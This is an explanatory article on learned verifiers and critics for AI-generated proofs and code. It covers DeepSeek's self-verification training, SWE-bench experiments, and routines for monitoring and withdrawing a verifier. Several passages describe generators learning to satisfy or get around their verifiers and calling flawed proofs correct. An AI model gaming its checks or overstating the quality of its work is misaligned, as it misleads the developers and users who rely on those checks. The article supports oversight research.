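The generator gets a small reward for admitting failure and a much larger one for solving the problem. If its proof is fatally flawed, it gets 0 for claiming full marks and 0.24 for scoring the proof 0 and explaining the flaw accurately. A complete proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

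With the second check in the verifier's reward, the average grade of its criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs stayed just as accurate. The second check also supplied those grades, so they aren't independent evidence that the criticisms improved. Still, the criticisms are the right thing to train for user feedback, because a correct score with an invented reason would send the reader looking for an error that doesn't exist.

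Labelling new proofs became harder as their errors became subtler. If a single analysis finds a certain error only 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 64 independent analyses finds it is 99.9%. But if each analysis of a correct proof has a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent error, the chance that at least one of 64 does so is 96%. The second check is needed to remove these false alarms.

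DeepSeek's procedure ran the second check several times on every analysis that reported a problem, and put the results to a vote. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score were upheld, the proof received that score. If no reported problem was upheld, the proof received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks. However, if the verifier never recognises a certain kind of error, the procedure will label proofs with that error as correct and train the next verifier to accept more of them.

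The final model did well in tests graded by people, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded some of the others.

| Test | Result | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Mathematical experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Mathematical experts |
| Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points | Mathematical experts |
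| 91 in-house problems | Higher average scores than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's final verifier |
| 31 problems from the 2024 olympiad shortlist | Scores rose with repeated revision | DeepSeek's final verifier |

The verifier's grades are weak evidence because the team had trained the generator to satisfy verifiers from the same series. The expert grades are much better evidence. The proofs that experts accepted as full solutions had also passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and for most of the other problems the model had identified real faults in its proof. But the three contests have only 24 problems in total, and solutions to the 2024 problems may have been in the training data. The results also took a lot of computing power, since the system began each problem with 64 proofs and 4,096 analyses (64 per proof), then revised the best proofs for up to 16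 rounds.

In the contests, one model both wrote and checked the proofs. Lu and colleagues advise against self-verification, but they tested general-purpose models that hadn't been specially trained as verifiers. Before its own special training, DeepSeek's generator also tended to call its flawed proofs correct. Models can evidently learn to check their own work if enough of the training signal comes from outside the model, in this case from experts' labels.

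### One verifier or two

If training against a verifier makes it less reliable, it may be unwise to use the same one both as a training reward and as a reviewer for people. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the two jobs need different designs. A check used in training can tolerate more false alarms and draw on extra information about the task, while a reviewer has to infer what the developer wanted, often from an incomplete specification. They also warn that a generator trained too hard to pass review may learn overly cautious or stylised habits that make the reviews less useful.

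One model can have two thresholds, so a different tolerance for false alarms doesn't in itself require two models. Access to extra information is a better reason for a second model, because changing a threshold can't make up for a missing specification. The most convincing reason is that the mistakes most likely to remain after training are the ones the reward didn't penalize, and a reviewer identical to the reward would miss them too. However, OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that compares one verifier with two. Its reviewer and generator also share an underlying model, so even a separate reviewer isn't fully independent.

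OpenHands uses a single critic to select attempts, stop early and choose training data. The critic improved selection and early stopping. Wang and colleagues tested its use in choosing training data by fine-tuning an open coding model on equal-sized sets of real sessions, chosen in different ways, and evaluating it on 500 SWE-bench tasks.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 233 |
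| Random segments | 231 |
| Segments chosen by the critic | 239 |
| Segments whose code all survived | 252 |

Training on the critic's choices gained six tasks, which could easily be chance, while training on examples chosen by actual outcomes gained 19. There was only one round of training on chosen examples, so the generator could not try outputs and learn which ones the critic overrated. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the critic would work as a reward in reinforcement learning.

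Shum and colleagues found that two of their early verifiers were almost equally good at selection, improving it by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When the team used them as training rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. Selection depends only on which candidate ranks first, but in training every candidate's score affects what the generator learns. The verifier that produced steady improvement had an AUC 0.095 higher and was about three times better calibrated, but a comparison of two verifiers can't show which difference mattered.

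Using their final verifier to select from 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%. Training with it produced a generator that solved 3 percentage points more tasks than one trained with execution-based feedback such as unit tests.

So developers can use one verifier for selection, early stopping and training if they test it separately for each use. None of these experiments supports using the training reward as the last check before a person relies on an output. That check should be something the developers have kept out of training, such as a second learned verifier, withheld tests or human review.

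### A routine for monitoring

Monitoring starts with a random sample of recent outputs, both accepted and rejected. Suppose the verifier accepted 6,000 of last month's 10,000 outputs. Annotators who can't see the verdicts label 200 accepted outputs and find 184 correct. They also label 200 rejected ones and find 30 correct. Scaled up, that is 5,520 correct outputs among the accepted and 600 among the rejected, so

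t = 5,520 / (5,520 + 600) = 0.90

f = 480 / (480 + 3,400) = 0.12

The accepted sample alone would have been enough to estimate accepted accuracy (92%) but not t or f. A selection system therefore has to store its rejected candidates, which nobody would otherwise see. The accepted sample is also too small to reveal a slight decline in accepted accuracy, since the 95% interval runs from about 87% to 95%. Developers can combine several months' samples as long as neither the generator nor the verifier has changed.

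Teams should also track what happens to accepted outputs, such as how many changes people revert, how many need a bug fix later and how often users dispute a finding. These signals take little extra work to collect, but they arrive late and miss bugs that nobody notices. Trębacz and colleagues rely on comparing reviews of model-written and human-written code, and they acknowledge that there is no clean, direct way to measure whether a model has learned to get around its own checks.

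A sudden change in the verifier's scores can give an earlier warning, and Wang and colleagues recommend monitoring their distribution. If the share of accepted outputs jumps from 60% to 75% after an update, the generator may have improved or f may have risen, and new labels are needed to determine which.

Developers should rerun the evaluation suite whenever the generator or the verifier changes. If only the verifier has changed, they can compare its old and new verdicts on each stored candidate. If the generator has changed, they need new candidates and new labels. A silent update by the hosting provider also counts as a change. Developers can prevent such updates by fixing the model version, where the provider allows it.

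During reinforcement learning, the generator changes continually, so the verifier has to be checked more often. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which covers mathematics, the team sampled 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint and had GPT-4o judge the generator's new answers. One verifier had done well on a fixed test set, but after about 450 training steps its scores diverged sharply from GPT-4o's. GPT-4o is now an old model and a fallible judge, but a stronger model or a small set of human labels could replace it.

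Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The generator answers with the scoring criteria in its prompt, and a program calculates how probable those answers are for the generator with and without the criteria. The difference shrinks as the generator learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak verifier, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, and in all four main runs its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. This measure can show when to stop training, but it can't detect a requirement that the criteria omit.

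### When to withdraw the verifier

Before launch, a team should agree on the conditions under which it would withdraw the verifier, since people who already depend on a tool may explain away bad results. The following conditions would suit a system that accepts outputs automatically and reports findings to users.

| What the team observes | What it does |
|---|---|
| The interval for accepted accuracy contains the required level | Label more outputs |
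| The whole interval lies below the required level | Stop automatic acceptance and send outputs to people |
| Selected outputs are no more accurate than the first answer or a majority vote | Return to the simpler method |
| The interval for one kind of finding lies below users' minimum precision | Hide that kind of finding |
| Either model has changed and nobody has rerun the suite | Suspend automatic acceptance until the results are in |
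| An accepted output causes serious harm | Suspend acceptance for that kind of task until someone finds the cause |

If the example system requires 90% accepted accuracy, the sample of 200 falls under the first condition. Another 800 labels with the same share correct would narrow the interval to about 90.2–93.5%, so the team could keep the verifier. Where a wrong output could do serious harm, suspending automatic acceptance while the labelling continues is safer.

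After a verifier is withdrawn, the system still needs a way to produce answers. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) describes one that doesn't need a verifier for the user's problem. A model writes related but easier programming problems, each with a reference program and tests, trains on them and then attempts the original problem. On hard competition problems, this raised average accuracy by 35 percentage points when no verifier was available, and its lead over other methods grew as the verifier got weaker. The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model, and the method didn't help when that model almost never solved the problem before the training. It also requires a separate training run for every problem, which would be too expensive for most products, and users would still have to check the answers themselves.
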